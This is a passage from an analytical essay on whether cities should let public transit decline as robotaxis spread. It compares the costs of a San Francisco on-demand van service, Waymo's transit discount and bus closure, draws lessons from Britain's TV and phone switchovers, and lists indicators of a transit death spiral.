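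Drivers also secure wheelchairs, give directions and handle bad behaviour, according to a reader's comment on Human Transit's *“Should We Let Public Transit Die?” My New Piece in Bloomberg* (2025). Captive users rely on this help more than most passengers do. London's Docklands Light Railway has no drivers but keeps an attendant on each train, which preserves the help but loses much of the saving from automation.

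### Joining the old service to the new

Another option is to use small vehicles for trips that large buses serve poorly. San Francisco studied a public van service for District 4, a mostly residential area by the ocean with about 85,500 people. Nearly everyone there lives near a transit stop, but a trip within the district is at least five times faster by car. Passengers would book a van by app or phone, wait about 15 minutes and pay the ordinary bus fare.

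| Service in San Francisco | Operating cost per trip |
|---|---|
| Bus | $6.59 |
| Light rail | $8.53 |
| Proposed District 4 van | $26.04 to $31.25 |
| Existing door-to-door service, mainly for disabled people | $91.19 |

Fares and advertising would cover about 4% of the vans' operating cost. The main problem is that each van would carry fewer than four passengers an hour. Even if removing the driver halved the hourly cost of $97, each trip would cost about $13, twice as much as by bus. A driverless van would need more than seven passengers an hour to match the bus's cost per trip, but similar services elsewhere carry two to five.

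The van compares much more favorably with the door-to-door service. If 29% of its passengers would otherwise have taken a $91 door-to-door trip, the savings would cover the van's lowest estimated operating cost. This estimate is optimistic because some of the door-to-door service's costs are fixed, and SFCTA reports that similar van services carry few wheelchair users. Still, the case for on-demand vans is strongest where they give captive users a better service than they have now.

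A city could also pay for robotaxi rides. San Francisco transit advocate Cyrus Hall estimates that a Waymo trip to a Caltrain station costs $15 to $20, less than the van would cost. But cheap door-to-door rides would be popular, and at $17.50 a ride, the city would spend as much as on the vans if demand were about 50% higher than the study forecast. Some of those extra riders would come from the bus. The study advised against using taxis and ride-hailing cars for overflow during the trial because the city could not predict the cost.

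Early schemes are cautious. Via (2025), a company that sells software to transit agencies, announced that Chandler, Arizona, would be the first city to offer Waymo rides through its public on-demand service. Los Angeles gives users of its Mobility Wallet, a payment card for transport, a discount on only two Waymo rides, according to LAist's *Waymo joins Metro's Mobility Wallet program with discounted trips*.

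### Waymo's transit discount

Waymo began its own scheme in the Bay Area in September 2026. A rider who pays for a Waymo trip and a transit trip with the same linked Visa card within two hours gets $2.85 in Waymo credit, equal to a San Francisco bus fare. The offer covers 27 transit agencies, and Waymo will lease 40 parking spaces at Caltrain stations, according to *Advocates Skeptical About Waymo's 'Transit Rewards' Program* (Rudick, 2026).

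Hall suspects that Waymo wants to give politicians an excuse not to improve transit. Adina Levin of Seamless Bay Area objects that ride-hailing costs far more than transit even with a discount, and that cars carrying one person cause congestion. But she thinks ride-hailing is useful where buses are infrequent, and recently took an Uber for the last two miles of a trip.

The credit lowers the price of the robotaxi but not of the bus. For someone choosing between a $2.85 bus and a $17.50 Waymo to the station, it reduces the difference from $14.65 to $11.80. Few people will switch for that. Those who do will still take the train, but the bus will lose them as riders, so the scheme is more likely to help Caltrain than Muni.

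Waymo's best evidence that it complements transit is a survey in its *Clean rides, clear benefits* (2024), in which 36% of San Francisco riders said they had used Waymo to connect to other forms of transit. The survey counts a person who did so once the same as one who does so daily, and does not show whether these riders would otherwise have walked, driven or taken a bus. Caltrain plans to evaluate connections to its stations during the trial, but the evaluation would need to ask passengers how they previously reached the station to be useful.

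### Closing a service well

Britain's switch from analogue to digital television shows how to close a service that some people still depend on. The government set a date for each region, beginning with the town of Whitehaven in 2007 and ending with Northern Ireland in 2012. BBC Two's analogue signal went first and the other channels followed a few weeks later, so people who had missed the publicity had some warning before they lost the rest.

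People aged 75 or over, and many disabled people, could have equipment installed for £40, or free if they were on a low income. About 1.3 million people used the scheme. The television licence fee provided its £603 million budget, but £230 million went unspent and helped to pay for broadband. The scheme therefore cost less than £300 per person. Closing the analogue signal also freed airwaves that the government later auctioned to mobile phone companies.

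Britain's move from copper telephone lines to internet calls went less smoothly. Some elderly and disabled people wear an alarm that calls for help through their landline, and in 2023 several of these alarms failed after phone companies moved their owners to the new system. The companies often didn't know which customers had an alarm. They paused compulsory transfers, and the industry moved the deadline from the end of 2025 to January 2027. A planned closure depends on identifying the captive users beforehand.

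Television was also an unusually easy case because one purchase solved the problem, whereas bus passengers need a replacement for every trip. The bus network in the previous section, which loses a tenth of its trips to robotaxis each year, carries 3,490 trips a day after ten years and needs $10,420 a day of public money. If the city closed it and sold passengers $15 robotaxi rides for the old $2 fare, it would pay about $45,400 a day.

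Closure becomes cheaper only when daily trips fall below about 1,100, which takes 21 years at that rate. If a robotaxi ride cost $8, closure would become cheaper after 15 years. A weak route can reach that point much sooner than the whole network, so a city might reasonably close routes one at a time.

Robotaxis would also struggle to meet peak demand on a busy route. If 600 people ride in the busiest hour, replacing a dozen buses would take about 170 robotaxis, assuming each carries 1.4 people per trip and makes 2.5 trips an hour. That is about 5% of Waymo's fleet for one route. In a paper for the Eno Center for Transportation that Lyft helped to fund, Truslow and Higgins argue that a company won't buy enough robotaxis for the peak because the cars would sit idle the rest of the day. They conclude that human drivers will remain to cover the peaks. This conclusion favors Lyft, but the economics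 are sound. Passengers who need to travel at rush hour or in bad weather would be the most likely to find no car.

### Walker's case against letting transit die

*Should Transit Agencies Panic?* (2018), a post on transit consultant Jarrett Walker's blog Human Transit, quotes his argument that "technology changes everything" had become a powerful excuse for letting transit wither, though this would worsen traffic and raise costs for people with little money. He says local government should start from what citizens want and treat technology as a tool.

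Walker's economic argument, in a 2025 Bloomberg article, is that labour is the main cost of carrying passengers in the United States, so a driver with a busload of people is much cheaper per passenger than a driver with one. He accepts that fully driverless cars could change this if they offered individual rides for a bus fare. But Waymo charges about as much as Uber and Lyft, and he doubts that the streets have room for all the cars. He also argues that "If you drive to the mall, bus riders subsidize you", presumably because shops recover the cost of free parking from all their customers.

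Walker's firm earns its fees from transit agencies, so he has an interest in their survival. His price argument is still right for most city routes today, as the closure calculations show. It is weaker for a bus that carries four people, and it will weaken further everywhere if robotaxi fares fall. His argument about street space does not depend on fares, so it is the more durable of the two in dense cities.

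### Telling a spiral from an ordinary decline

An official can estimate the loop gain from figures that most agencies already collect. Suppose a route loses 5% of its riders and the agency responds by cutting service. Over the next year the route loses another 3%, while similar routes with unchanged service lose 1%. The cut probably caused the extra 2%, so the loop gain is about 0.4 (2% divided by 5%) and the decline should level off. If the extra loss were 5% or more, it would not. Data from a single route are too noisy, so the official should average many routes. The comparison is fair only if the agency did not pick the routes that were already doing worst for the cuts.

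Other figures can give an earlier warning:

- **Order of events.** If app use jumps only after a branch closes, the cause is probably provider-led withdrawal.
- **Source of the money.** An agency that pays for daily service out of repair or pension money, as in Philadelphia and at the US Postal Service, has not closed its gap.
- **Who remains.** A rising share of passengers on disability or low-income fares suggests that the people with alternatives have gone.
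- **The worst-served users.** An agency should publish the wait for its worst-served tenth of users as well as the average.
- **How many users have tried the substitute.** A yearly survey would reveal that captive riders now have an alternative before ticket sales fall.

A large fall in use is weak evidence of a death spiral on its own. Use of Danish letter mail and pre-pandemic American buses fell substantially without much of a spiral.

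Each response breaks a different part of the argument, so an official needs to know which premise is doing the damage.

| Response | Premise it breaks | Where it suits | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal minimum | The provider cuts quality (3) | Cash, post, phone lines and buses near a tipping point | The provider cuts whatever the rule leaves out |
| Automation | Costs fall by less than income (2) | Metros, and later busy bus routes | The city keeps the savings and the timetable stays the same |
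| Joining old and new | Users leave (1), and captive users lose out (6) | Suburbs, late evenings and disabled passengers | Cheap rides draw people off the bus, and the bill grows |
| Planned closure with help | Captive users lose out (6) | Services with a replacement that people buy once | Nobody has identified the people who cannot switch |
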